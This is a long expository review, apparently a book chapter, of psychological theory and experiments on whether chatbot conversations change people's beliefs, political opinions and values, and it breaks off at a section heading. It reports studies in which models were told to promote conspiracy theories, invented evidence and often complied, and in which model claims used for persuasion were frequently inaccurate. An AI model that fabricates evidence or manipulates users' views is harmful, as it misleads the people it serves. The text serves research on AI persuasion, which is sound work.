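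According to Haidt's social intuitionist model, quick intuitions cause moral judgments, and reasoning usually comes afterwards to defend them. Reasons can persuade other people, but only by triggering new intuitions in them. A friend's judgment can also influence someone directly, even if the friend gives no reasons. Discussion will probably bring two people closer together if at least one of them has no strong intuition, but if both start with strong and opposite intuitions, as in a debate over abortion, it will probably do little or drive them further apart. Haidt allows that people sometimes reason their way to a judgment alone, but thinks this is rare.

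In one study Haidt cites, Americans and Brazilians judged offensive but harmless acts, such as eating one's dead pet dog. Most said that nobody was hurt but still called the acts wrong, and how much the acts would bother them predicted their judgments better than their claims about harm did. Taboos like these are the easiest cases for Haidt's model, though, and he presents it as a plausible alternative rather than established fact. A quick reaction may also come from earlier reasoning. Someone who gave up meat because of an argument may feel disgust at the sight of a steak ten years later.

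The model suggests that a chatbot's facts matter less than the feelings they arouse, and that its opinions will influence users more if they come to treat it as a friend. But the model is meant to explain moral judgments and doesn't address moral commitments.

### Three ways of accepting influence

The psychologist Herbert Kelman asked why some changes of mind last and others don't. *Interests, Relationships, Identities* (Kelman, 2006) reviews fifty years of work on three processes of influence. In compliance, people go along with someone to get a reward or approval. In identification, they accept a view because it is part of a relationship that helps define who they are. In internalization, they accept a view because it fits their values.

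Kelman tested this in an experiment published in 1958. Black first-year college students heard one of four recorded interviews about an aspect of the Supreme Court's 1954 ruling on school segregation. The speaker seemed either powerful, attractive, credible or none of these. The students then filled in three questionnaires, which produced the pattern Kelman had predicted:

| Speaker | Speaker in mind and able to check answers | Speaker in mind only | Neither |
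|---|---|---|---|
| Powerful (compliance) | Influence | No influence | No influence |
| Attractive (identification) | Influence | Influence | No influence |
| Credible (internalization) | Influence | Influence | Influence |

A questionnaire that appears right after a chat, in the same window, resembles the second condition, so researchers can't use it to distinguish identification from internalization. An unrelated survey weeks later is closer to the third condition.

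Internalization doesn't require new values. An attitude can last and spread because it rests on a value the person already holds. In another of Kelman's experiments, people heard a message in favour of a new science education programme. One version explained how the programme would promote personal responsibility, which they already considered important, while another associated it with groups they looked up to. The first version produced attitudes that depended less on the speaker and spread more readily to other issues.

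Identification is more directly relevant to deep values because it involves people's sense of who they are. Kelman added it to his theory partly after studying religious conversion and "brainwashing", which changed what people believed but left the new beliefs heavily dependent on outside support.

### Learning one's values from one's own words

People may also persuade themselves. Bardi and Goodwin describe two theories of how this happens. In one, people who have publicly defended a view come to believe it because saying one thing and thinking another is uncomfortable. In the other, people infer their values from their own behaviour, much as an outsider would.

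An early study by Kelman gives mixed support to the idea of self-persuasion. Schoolchildren heard a message about comic books that went against their views, then wrote essays about it. Children offered a sure reward for agreeing were the most likely to agree in their essays, but those given a freer choice changed their attitudes more. Perhaps children who couldn't attribute their essays to a reward concluded that they believed what they had written. But in the freer group, even children whose essays disagreed with the message changed their attitudes more, so self-persuasion can't be the whole explanation.

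Rokeach tried to change values directly. He had people rank their values and then showed them an unflattering interpretation of the ranking, for example that it made them look selfish. Their values changed, and by similar amounts whether or not they accepted the interpretation. This needn't contradict Hume, since the method relies on people's existing wish to think well of themselves. The change could also be a demand effect, because people who have just been told their answers look selfish have an obvious reason to answer differently next time.

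A chatbot is well placed to encourage self-persuasion because its users write half the conversation. It can ask someone why loyalty matters to them, help them word the answer, and return to the subject the next day. Bardi and Goodwin think this kind of repetition is usually necessary for lasting change, though they say one long discussion may be enough if it makes a person think hard. They expect people to resist direct attempts to persuade them, and attribute most value change to other causes, such as new circumstances and new groups.

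### Predictions for three settings

Most of these theories predate chatbots, so the predictions below are inferences from them.

| Theory | Short factual chat | Long advisory relationship | Immersion in a group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hume and Williams | Beliefs and attitudes change, but terminal values stay the same | Many attitudes change, and any new desires grow out of old ones | Terminal values may change, but through feeling and habit more than argument |
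| Reflective equilibrium | The user may resolve one inconsistency | Principles may change as the user works through many cases | Change depends on how freely members can question the group |
| Callard and Paul | Almost no change in values | Values change if the user practises something new or enters a new way of life | Values can change greatly, because members live differently |
| Haidt | Little changes unless a fact triggers a new intuition | Moral judgments move towards the adviser's if the user sees it as a friend | Members adopt the group's judgments, often without argument |
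| Kelman | Attitudes last if they fit the user's existing values | The user may identify with the adviser, and the change depends on that relationship | Identity changes, but needs the group's support |
| Self-persuasion | Little changes if the user mostly reads | Values change if the user keeps stating them and acting on them | Values change as members speak and act for the group |

Nearly all the theories predict that a short factual chat won't change deep values, so an experiment that finds no change won't show which theory is right. Studying long advisory relationships would be more informative, especially if researchers kept following users after they stopped using the chatbot. If Hume is right, changes that rested on false claims should disappear once users learn the truth. Changes that came from identification should fade as the relationship does, but a user who has come to love running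 should keep running after it ends.

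## Experiments on conspiracy theories and other factual beliefs

A conspiracy theory is a claim about facts, for example that the US government secretly planned the attacks of 11 September 2001. Psychologists have often explained belief in such theories by the needs it meets, such as a feeling of control, a sense of being special or a place in a group. If they are right, facts should have little effect on the belief, and a chatbot that could talk people out of it might be changing something deeper than a belief.

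### The 2024 experiments

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) reported on 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Participants described the theory and their evidence for it in their own words. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo condensed each description into one sentence, and participants rated their confidence that the sentence was true, from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true).

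The model then argued against the theory for three rounds, which took about eight minutes. It had each person's reasons and could answer them directly. A control group talked with the same model about firefighters, the American medical system or whether they preferred cats or dogs. Afterwards everyone rated their theory again.

In the first of two experiments, the conversation reduced belief by an average of 16.8 points more than the control chat did (d = 1.15). In the second, the difference was 12.3 points (d = 0.79). These are large effects for an eight-minute conversation, but most people in the first experiment didn't give up their theory. About 27% of those who had the conversation finished below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the control group.

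The researchers surveyed participants in the first experiment again after ten days and two months. They found no significant change since the end of the conversation, so close to 100% of the effect persisted. Even if everyone who dropped out had returned to their original belief, the effect would still have been 12.7 points. A change in a factual belief can therefore easily pass the test of lasting for weeks.

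About 1% of participants named a conspiracy that really happened, such as MK Ultra, a secret CIA programme of mind-control experiments, and their belief in it didn't fall. They may have weighed the model's arguments and found them weak, or the model may have produced few arguments against a true claim. In either case, the drop in belief among other participants depended on good evidence against their theories.

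### Noise, politeness and the speaker

Participants in these studies start with high belief ratings, so some of the fall could be regression to the mean. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) tested this with a newer model, GPT-5.2. Belief fell by 14.6 points after a conversation about the theory and by 1.4 points after an unrelated one, so regression explains very little of the fall.

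The sentence that people rated often included their own evidence for the theory, so a lower rating might have meant only that they now doubted that evidence, such as a particular photograph, but still believed the theory. When the researchers left the evidence out of the sentence, belief fell just as much.

A control group that chats about cats can't rule out that participants reported less belief just to be polite, but other comparisons in *Just the Facts* help. When the researchers warned participants that the AI would try to change their minds, belief fell by 9.1 points, close to the 10.9 points without a warning. If participants had been trying to please the researchers, the warning should have made the effect bigger. In another version, the AI called the theory false and tried to persuade people without evidence or arguments. Participants could guess what the researchers wanted just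 as easily, but belief fell by only 3.8 points. Politeness therefore probably explains a few points at most, although people who have just heard good arguments may feel more pressure to look reasonable than people who have heard none.

According to Nautilus' *Conspiracy Theorists Can Be Deprogrammed*, the former poker champion Annie Duke had a different explanation for the 2024 result. She suspected that people were more open-minded because talking to a machine doesn't trigger their identity the way talking to a person does.

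Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, told some of their 955 participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an expert. Both groups were talking to GPT-4o. The label made no detectable difference to how much beliefs changed. Belief in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points, and belief in other claims that most experts reject, such as pseudoscience, fell by about 5. The deception only partly worked. Of the participants told they were talking to an expert, 45% later wrote something that clearly assumed a human, and 21% suspected an AI.

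Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, did find a difference, but it was the opposite of what Duke's idea implies. Participants discussed a conspiracy theory about COVID-19. Compared with a control group, belief fell by 7.9 points among those who thought they were talking to an AI and by 13.8 points among those who thought they were talking to a human. Participants also considered the supposed human more neutral. People can be wary of chatbots too. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that models are less persuasive about factual misconceptions when people see them as politically biased.

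### Theories that nobody discussed

A change of deep values should show up on issues the conversation didn't cover. In the first 2024 experiment, Costello and colleagues also asked about 15 well-known conspiracy theories. Belief in the ones a participant had already believed fell by 9.4 points on average after the conversation, compared with 3.3 points in the control group. A gap of 5.3 points remained two months later.

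Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*. They ran one experiment with 472 people within days of the attempt to kill Donald Trump in July 2024, and another with 1,042 people about a week after the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. All participants suspected a conspiracy behind the event. Compared with a chat about cats and dogs, a conversation with Google's Gemini model reduced belief in their theory by 7.0 points after the Trump shooting and by 7.5 points after Kirk's death.

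Little was known about the man who shot at Trump, so Gemini had few facts to offer. It used more of the conversation to recommend patience and reliable sources, advice that people could apply to any theory. Two months later, police found a second gunman near Trump, and 270 of the original believers answered questions about him. The odds of saying that only a powerful few would ever know the truth were about half as high among those who had discussed the first shooting with Gemini as among the others.

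In a follow-up to the Kirk experiment about a month later, 872 participants answered questions about a shooting at a church in Michigan. The earlier conversation had made no difference to their suspicions about it. They scored 3.3 points lower on belief in other popular conspiracy theories, but the difference shrank to 2.3 points and was no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for which participants had returned.

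The effect is therefore likely to spread somewhat to other theories, but this may be only a change in beliefs. Someone who learns that the evidence for one secret plot was weak might conclude that evidence for secret plots is usually weak, much as Tom might conclude from one refund that governments generally compensate the poor. It would be more interesting if people had come to care more about getting things right. They should then also become slower to believe stories that flatter their own side, which researchers can't test by asking only about conspiracy theories.

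### Raising a belief and correcting it

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with a total of 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a chatbot then argued either for or against it.

In the first experiment, a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards lowered belief in the theory by 12.1 points when arguing against it and raised belief by 13.6 points when arguing for it. The standard version raised belief by 11.9 points when arguing for the theory. When told to use only accurate arguments, the model raised belief by only 4.6 points but still lowered it by 11.0. In the fourth experiment, GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory despite being told to promote it, so belief fell by 14 points. Three other leading models, from Anthropic, Google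 and xAI, mostly followed the instruction and raised belief by 16 to 23 points.

After the chatbot had argued for a theory, the researchers told participants that it had misled them, and its false claims were rebutted in a second conversation. In the first experiment, belief then fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before the study. One participant in the second experiment started out 49% confident that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. The participant's confidence rose to 99% after GPT-4o supported this claim with invented evidence, then fell to 10% after the correction.

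The speed of this reversal is good evidence that a belief had changed. The correction supplied only facts, including the fact that the chatbot had made things up, and people became less confident once the evidence was discredited. In the same way, Tom turns against the petrol tax again when he hears that there will be no refund.

The correction doesn't show that only beliefs changed, because the rating that fell measured belief in the theory. A participant could stop believing in the aircraft but keep a new hostility to the government from the conversation. Correction was also easier because it came within minutes, before participants could tell their friends about the theory, join a group or find other reasons to believe it, and because they had been undecided to begin with.

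Some of the first conversation's effect may also have lasted after the correction. In the first experiment, participants' average belief started at about 55. It fell to about 43 among those whose chatbot argued against the theory, and to about 49 among those whom the chatbot misled and then corrected. The gap may only reflect the different tasks, since the chatbot argued against the whole theory in one case and corrected particular false claims in the other.

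### What people say they would do

In their second 2024 experiment, Costello and colleagues asked about behaviour. After talking with the chatbot, people were more willing to unfollow social media accounts that promoted their theory, and to ignore or argue with other believers. Their willingness to join a protest in support of the theory did not clearly fall, but few had wanted to join one in the first place.

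In the last of the 2026 experiments on promoting conspiracy theories, participants wrote a social media post about the theory and said how likely they would be to share it. When the chatbot argued against the theory, the proportion who would share a post supporting it fell by 24 percentage points. When it argued in favour, the proportion rose by 9 points at most, and even that could have been chance. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they share than about what they privately believe, since sharing something false can damage their reputation.

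This matters for identity, which partly depends on how people present themselves to others. The chatbot could make someone find a theory more plausible without making them willing to be seen as a believer.

After Kirk's death, Costello and colleagues also asked whether people thought political violence was justified. The conversation made no difference, but support averaged only about 12 on a 100-point scale in the control group, so it couldn't have fallen far.

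Participants gave these answers without actually unfollowing a friend or publishing a post, so it is still unknown whether the change would hold if acting on it required them to give something up.

### When a belief is part of an identity

Most people can be wrong about John F. Kennedy's death without living any differently. Conspiracy theories that involve prejudice or party loyalty are the most likely to affect deep values.

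*Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, by Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, studied 1,224 Americans who believed at least one of six such theories, for example that powerful Jewish families manipulate world events. A conversation with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet reduced belief by 13.1 points more than a chat about working from home did. It also reduced belief by 9.3 points more than a notice telling a third group that their belief was a dangerous conspiracy theory. Because the notice showed that group what the researchers thought, this difference is further evidence against politeness toward the researchers as the main cause.

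Participants also rated how favourably they saw Jews, from 0 to 100. Overall, the conversation raised these ratings by less than one point, too small a change to distinguish from zero. But most participants didn't view Jews unfavourably to begin with. Among the 266 who started below 50, ratings rose by 7.3 points more after the conversation than in the control group, so regression to the mean can't explain the difference.

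A warmer rating is a change of attitude, but it may have followed from the change of belief. A man who dislikes Jews partly because he thinks a few Jewish families control the banks has one less reason to dislike them once he stops believing that. Someone who was prejudiced first and adopted the theory later as an excuse could drop the theory and stay just as hostile.

A month later, about half of the change in belief remained. Rabb and colleagues report a similar figure for favourability among people who had started below 50, but that figure comes from comparing each person's immediate change with their later one. When the researchers compared the groups at the follow-up, they found a difference in belief but none in favourability, so it isn't clear that the warmer feelings lasted.

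Other studies asked how much a theory mattered to the person who held it. In 2024, Costello and colleagues found smaller effects among people who considered their theory important to their personal beliefs or understanding of the world. Even among those who rated it most important, confidence fell 5.8 points more than in the control group. *Just the Facts* also asked whether friends and family shared the theory. The conversation still reduced belief by 7.3 points among the quarter of participants with the most support from them.

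Political beliefs also seem able to change, though one small study suggests otherwise. In *Reducing Conspiratorial Belief in 2020 Election Fraud Using ChatGPT*, a master's thesis at the University of Maryland, Conway (2025) had 15 people discuss election fraud with ChatGPT and 10 discuss the best kind of music. The median change was zero in both groups. Conway concludes that brief rebuttals rarely shift beliefs that rest on moral conviction or party identity. But with only 15 people discussing fraud, the study could easily have missed an effect as large as the 10.6 points Costello and colleagues found for theories about fraud in the same election.

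An average effect can still include people who resist. Dollman (2025), in *Debunkbot Analysis*, examined data from a public website where anyone could try the chatbot. Of the visitors, 61% became less certain of their theory, 23% didn't change and 17% became more certain. The most common pair of certainty ratings was 100 before the conversation and 100 after. There was no control group, so some of the increases may be noise. The visitors were mostly well-educated Democrats, and some were trolls.

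In *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) reexamined the transcripts of the 2024 conversations and found that resistance was central for the participants most invested in a theory. Some dismissed the chatbot as naive or gullible. One wrote, "You interpret everything as sunshine and rainbows but the world is much darker." Wardle and colleagues argue that ratings before and after a chat don't capture how people make sense of the chatbot, and that arguing with resistant people could strengthen their beliefs.

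Some of this criticism is hard to dispute, because the person who wrote about sunshine and rainbows was defending a view of the whole world, which a rating of one theory barely measures. But quotations don't show how common such resistance was, and the averages already include the people who resisted. Combining three experiments, *Just the Facts* also found that conversations worked better on people who trusted AI, but still reduced belief by about 10.7 points among those with low trust.

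A conspiracy belief is still a belief, however much of someone's identity depends on it. But losing it could change a person deeply, as losing his faith changed Daniel. For example, a man who runs an online forum about 11 September conspiracy theories might have all his friends there and think of himself as one of the few who see through the official lies. If he gave up the theory, he might lose both his friends and that view of himself.

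Costello and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether the chatbot would work on people who are active in conspiracy groups. In the latest experiment, average confidence fell from about 80 to 66, and more than three quarters of the people who started on the "true" side of the scale didn't cross to the other side. A man who runs a conspiracy forum will probably keep running it if he is still 66% sure that the government planned the attacks.

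## Experiments on policy opinions and candidate choice

Unlike the truth of a conspiracy theory, whether a city should charge drivers can't be settled by evidence alone, because it also depends on what people care about. A chatbot that changes someone's opinion of the charge may have changed a belief, as with Tom, or a value, as with Maria. The large political trials mostly measured only people's final attitudes.

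### British policy opinions

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these trials, three experiments with 42,357 British people. Many took part more than once, which brings the total number of participants reported to 76,977. Each time, the participant discussed one of 707 political statements with one of 19 language models, which argued for the statement. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

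Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The conversation moved them 9.4 points towards the model's side, compared with a control group that nobody tried to persuade. Among people who initially disagreed with the statement, the shift was 15.2 points. Among participants who had talked with GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the immediate effect remained a month later.

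GPT-4o wrote about half of the original list of statements. Like the voters in Converse's panel, many participants probably had no firm opinion on the statement they were given.

If Ruth rates the traffic charge 40, a 9-point shift takes her to 49, still slightly against it, and her answers on two ordinary days might differ by nearly as much. But in a town of 1,000 people, with ten at each point on the scale, moving everyone up 9 points would take 90 people across the middle and raise the number of supporters from 500 to 590. Even a 3-point shift would win over 30 people, enough to turn a 485–515 defeat into a 515–485 victory. If nearly everyone either loves or hates the charge, though, few people are close enough to the middle to cross it.

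An average also doesn't show who moved. An average of nine points could mean that everybody moved by nine, or that one person in ten moved by ninety and nobody else moved. A trial with a modest average could therefore include a few people whose values changed.

### Three elections

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues studied 2,306 Americans before the 2024 presidential election, and 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles before their national elections in 2025. Each participant talked with an AI that favoured one of the two leading candidates. Before and after the conversation, participants placed themselves on a 100-point scale from one candidate to the other.

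Americans who talked with the pro-Trump AI ended up 2.9 points closer to Donald Trump than those who talked with the pro-Harris AI. The equivalent gap was 10.0 points in Canada and 9.9 in Poland. These gaps are between groups whose chatbots argued for opposite sides, so each chatbot moved people by only about half as much. The 9.4-point effect in the British trials is relative to people whom nobody tried to persuade, so it is nearly twice the Canadian effect.

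Voting intentions also shifted. The share of people who said they would vote for Kamala Harris was 3.1 percentage points higher after a pro-Harris conversation than after one in which the AI argued for her opponent. In Canada, the same difference for Mark Carney was 8.4 points. These figures reflect how people said they would vote that day, not actual votes.

More than a month later, Lin and colleagues surveyed the Americans again and estimated that about a third of the effect on candidate preference persisted. They got this figure by checking how well each person's immediate change predicted their later one. With this method, errors in people's first answers can look like persistence. Suppose a woman whose usual answer is 20 carelessly answers 28 at the start, then answers 20 after the conversation and 20 again a month later. Her change appears to have lasted in full, even though the chatbot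 had no effect on her. The researchers adjusted for people's first answers, but that doesn't solve the problem if those answers were inaccurate, and the simulations they used to check the method assumed they were accurate.

Comparing the two groups directly at the follow-up avoids this problem. In that comparison, 26% of the original effect remained, which is too small to distinguish from zero with the number of people who returned. The American result is therefore weak evidence that a change in candidate preference lasts.

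### Did identity protect the presidential vote?

The same researchers asked about 500 people in Massachusetts about a 2024 ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs. Among the 193 without strong views on it, those whose AI argued for the measure ended up 22.7 points more favourable to it than those whose AI argued against it. That gap is almost eight times as large as the one in the experiment on Harris and Trump.

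It is tempting to conclude that Americans' party identity protected their choice of president. But the 22.7 points leaves out everyone with strong views, while the presidential figure includes committed supporters of both candidates. When the AI argued against the measure to its strong supporters, their support fell by only 5.6 points compared with a control group, although no party loyalty was at stake. (Strong opponents moved by 14.8 points in the other direction, so strong views don't always hold.)

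People also knew far more about Trump than about psychedelics. After nine years of news about him, an eight-minute conversation had little to add. Canadians and Poles have party loyalties too, but they moved more than three times as much as Americans. Carney and Karol Nawrocki, one of the two Polish candidates, had only just entered electoral politics. Familiarity explains these results at least as well as identity does. Researchers could separate the two by studying a local race in which people identify strongly with a party but know almost nothing about its candidate.

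Participants also rated how they felt about the parties or their voters. In the United States, the two groups differed little in how they felt about Democrats and Republicans after the conversations. In Canada, people felt 2 to 4 points warmer towards a party if their AI had argued for its candidate rather than the opponent, and in Poland they felt about 5 points warmer towards the candidate's voters. Someone can like a candidate's voters more without starting to think of herself as one of them, so even the Polish result doesn't show a change of identity.

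### From psychedelics to other drugs

The Massachusetts participants also rated several related policies, so the study can show whether the change spread beyond the ballot measure. The table gives the effects in points:

| Attitude towards | Strong opponents, AI in favour | Strong supporters, AI against | No strong view, gap between the two AIs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ballot measure | +14.8 | −5.6 | 22.7 |
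| Legal psychedelics | +17.2 | −5.1 | 16.1 |
| Legalizing drugs in general | +7.6 | −4.1 | 8.9 |
| Legal synthetic drugs | +3.1* | −3.0* | 5.3 |
| Legal cannabis | −1.3* | +1.7* | 2.6* |

\* Too small to distinguish from zero.

If the AI had made people value personal freedom more, their support for legal cannabis should also have risen, and there is no clear sign that it did. Cannabis had been legal in Massachusetts for years, so perhaps most people had already made up their minds about it. Some of the change in attitudes to "drugs in general" is automatic, because psychedelics are drugs. The rest could easily come from a belief, for example that drugs are less dangerous than people say. Lin and colleagues didn't ask what participants believed about the other drugs, so the result can't rule out a small change in values, but a large one would probably have shown up in attitudes to cannabis.

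### Newer models against advertisements and experts

Recent models are more persuasive than the ones in the election trials. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven of them in two experiments with 19,145 participants. One question was whether illegal immigrants should be eligible for the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. A conversation with a chatbot raised the share of people in favour by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a video of a human advocate.

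The chatbots raised opposition to a minimum wage increase by 13.6 percentage points. A technical fault had left the advertisement blank, so the researchers estimated its effect at 5.9 points by taking the result of an earlier study and adjusting it for differences between the two studies' participants.

The videos lasted a minute at most, while a typical chatbot wrote about 600 words over seven turns. The chatbots may have been more persuasive partly because they had more time. The figures count people who crossed over to one side, so they aren't comparable with an average shift on a 100-point scale. Chen and colleagues measured opinions only right after the conversation, so it's unclear how long the advantage lasted.

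*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found practically no overall difference in persuasiveness between older models and people. A year later, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI was clearly more persuasive. It reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In three of them, British participants discussed a policy by text with either an AI or a human, without being told which. The expert debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, chose the issues themselves and had about eight hours of paid preparation.

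| Human persuader | Shift compared with control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Among participants who initially opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking with an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with a human. Some would have switched to support anyway because of regression to the mean, but that applies equally to both groups.

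The AI seems to have beaten the debaters because it wrote more, and faster. It wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made it write messages as short and slow as a debater's, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. This result fits poorly with the idea that the AI has special access to people's deeper motives.

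In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, 2,782 participants rated the same policies again. The AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to detect. So about 14% of the AI's effect persisted, which easily passes the test of lasting for weeks, but the rest was gone within a year.

People mostly drifted back to their old opinions, as Kiley and Vaisey's account of settled dispositions predicts. In the 2024 conspiracy experiments, by contrast, the full effect remained after two months. Perhaps a belief that rests on one piece of evidence doesn't return once that evidence is refuted, while an opinion on housing or tax rests on many reasons, and the news keeps supplying more. The trials used different models, issues and intervals, though, so their combined results don't show how persuasion fades over time. People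 who talk with a chatbot every day might also be persuaded again before their opinions can drift back.

### False claims and polite answers

None of these trials measured what happens to political opinions after a false claim is corrected. In the 2025 British trials, an automated check rated 19% of the models' claims as inaccurate. In the later trials, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relation between the share of a persuader's claims that were false and participants' feeling that the persuader had made things up.

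Researchers could still go back to participants, correct the false claims, and measure whether their opinions shift back. Some may, since the effects in Canada and Poland fell by more than half when the AI was told to avoid facts, which suggests that new beliefs caused much of the change.

It is harder to rule out that participants changed their answers to be polite. According to Nature Asia (2025), participants in the election trials knew that the AI would try to persuade them. But they could guess the desired answer just as well when a human debater argued for it, so politeness is a poor explanation for the AI's lead over human debaters. Hackenburg and colleagues add that people are unlikely to be giving polite answers many months later. This is a good reason to think the 1.9 points that remained were not due to politeness, but it doesn't rule out politeness as an explanation for the 11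 points that disappeared.

### Writing with a slanted assistant

An AI can also influence opinions without openly arguing. In an early experiment, reported in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant that suggested how to continue their sentences, which the researchers had set up to favour one side. These people's posts leaned towards that side, and so did their own answers in a survey afterwards.

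In *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues*, Williams-Ceci and colleagues later found the same effect on other social issues in two experiments with 2,582 participants. Most participants didn't notice the slant, and warning them about it didn't protect them. The suggestions influenced people more when they appeared as people wrote than when people read them as a list.

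This last result fits the self-persuasion theories, in which people come to believe what they have said. If most participants didn't notice the slant, they had less reason to agree with it out of politeness. But the surveys came straight after the writing, and someone who has just written that social media is harmful may want to sound consistent. The survey questions were also about the issue itself, so the experiments show a change of attitude but don't establish whether the writers' values changed.

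If a slanted assistant can change values, it is more likely to do so when people write about themselves. A person who lets an assistant finish sentences in her job applications, wedding speeches and letters to her children is repeatedly using its suggestions to express what she cares about.

### Petitions and donations

Taking an inconvenient action is a stronger sign of changed values than moving a slider on a survey. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models ask British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, people had to go to another website, enter their name and email address and agree to receive emails from the campaign. A conversation lasting about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and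 19.7 in another.

These signatures mostly don't look like the result of new values. The conversations increased signing mainly among people who already supported the cause, but changed opinions mainly among those who didn't. Across 15 versions of the conversation, the ones that changed opinions most did not win more signatures (the correlation was 0.05). Many signers seem to have already cared about the cause and just needed to be asked to sign.

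The trial with canvassers compared how well they and Claude Opus 4.6 could raise money for the charity Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had spent seven years raising funds for the charity. Afterwards, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus. The average donation was 6.6 pence higher among people who had talked with canvassers, and 21.3 pence higher among those who had talked with the AI, than among people who had chatted about something unrelated.

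Hackenburg and colleagues had told the AI to explain what a donation achieves, and this explanation alone can change what people do. Suppose a woman values helping a child at +5 and keeping her pound at +3. If she thinks the pound has a 0.4 chance of helping, giving it away is worth 0.4 × 5 = 2 to her, so she keeps it. If the AI convinces her that the chance is 0.8, giving is worth 4, so she donates, although she still values helping a child at +5.

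About four and a half months later, participants who returned received another £1 and the same choice. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on how much they gave. If the first conversation had made people care much more about children in need, they should still have been giving more. However, a small change could have gone undetected, and £1 is such a small sacrifice that either result would have been weak evidence of how much they cared.

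A better test would give people a larger sum months later to divide among several charities, including a children's hospital that the AI never mentioned. Someone who had come to care more about children would probably give more to the hospital too, but someone who had only learned that Save the Children spends its money well would not.

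## Facts compared with emotional and moral appeals

In the petrol tax example, Tom's chatbot gave him a fact and changed only a belief. This might suggest that only appeals to feelings or moral principles can change people's values. If so, knowing which arguments persuade people would help show whether their values are changing. In the largest political trials, facts persuaded people most.

### Eight ways to persuade

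For each conversation in the British trials, Hackenburg and colleagues gave the model one of eight instructions at random. The simplest was just to be as persuasive as possible, and another was to present plenty of facts and evidence. Four others were to tell stories, to point out that similar people agree, to draw out the person's own views before arguing (as in deep canvassing), and to use moral reframing (arguing for a position in terms of values the listener already holds). The remaining two mixed several techniques.

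Models instructed to use facts moved people by 10.6 points, 27% more than the 8.3 points with the plain instruction. No other instruction moved people as much. Models told to use moral reframing or deep canvassing were less persuasive than models given the plain instruction.

The number of facts seems to matter a lot for persuasion. A version of GPT-4o from March 2025 made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when told to use facts, and fewer than 10 otherwise. Across the eight instructions, each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues also picked the 500 conversations they expected to be most persuasive, based on the model, its training and its instructions. These moved people by 15.9 points and contained 22.5 claims on average, compared with 5.6 in a typical conversation. But the researchers randomized the instructions, not the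 number of claims, so conversations with more claims may have differed in other ways, such as how confident the model sounded.

Many of the extra claims were wrong. When GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions. *How do AI models persuade?*, the UK AI Security Institute's summary of the trials, suggests that a model making a lot of claims may run out of reliable ones. One of Meta's Llama models was no more persuasive when the researchers told it to make facts up than when they gave it the ordinary instruction to use facts, so the lower accuracy doesn't show that false claims persuade people better than true ones.

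### Taking the facts away

In Canada and Poland, Lin and colleagues told some of their chatbots not to use facts. The table shows how far people moved towards the candidate the AI supported, in points:

| Candidate | With facts | Without facts |
|---|---|---|
| Mark Carney (Canada) | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Pierre Poilievre (Canada) | 5.2 | 2.5 |
| Rafał Trzaskowski (Poland) | 5.2 | 1.9 |
| Karol Nawrocki (Poland) | 5.2 | 0.4* |

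\* Too small to distinguish from zero.

The effect fell by more than half in every case. But besides removing facts, Lin and colleagues had told these chatbots to keep to generalities and not to use rational argument, counterevidence or critical thinking, which left mostly analogies. One chatbot compared the economy to a garden and Carney to a skilled gardener. The researchers didn't ask the AI to appeal to fairness, loyalty or compassion instead, so the result shows that people want reasons, but not whether moral reasons would have worked as well as factual ones.

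Without facts, the chatbot supporting Nawrocki moved his own supporters 3.3 points towards his opponent. Perhaps people who hear only general praise of a candidate begin to suspect that there is nothing specific to praise.

### Four arguments for selling kidneys

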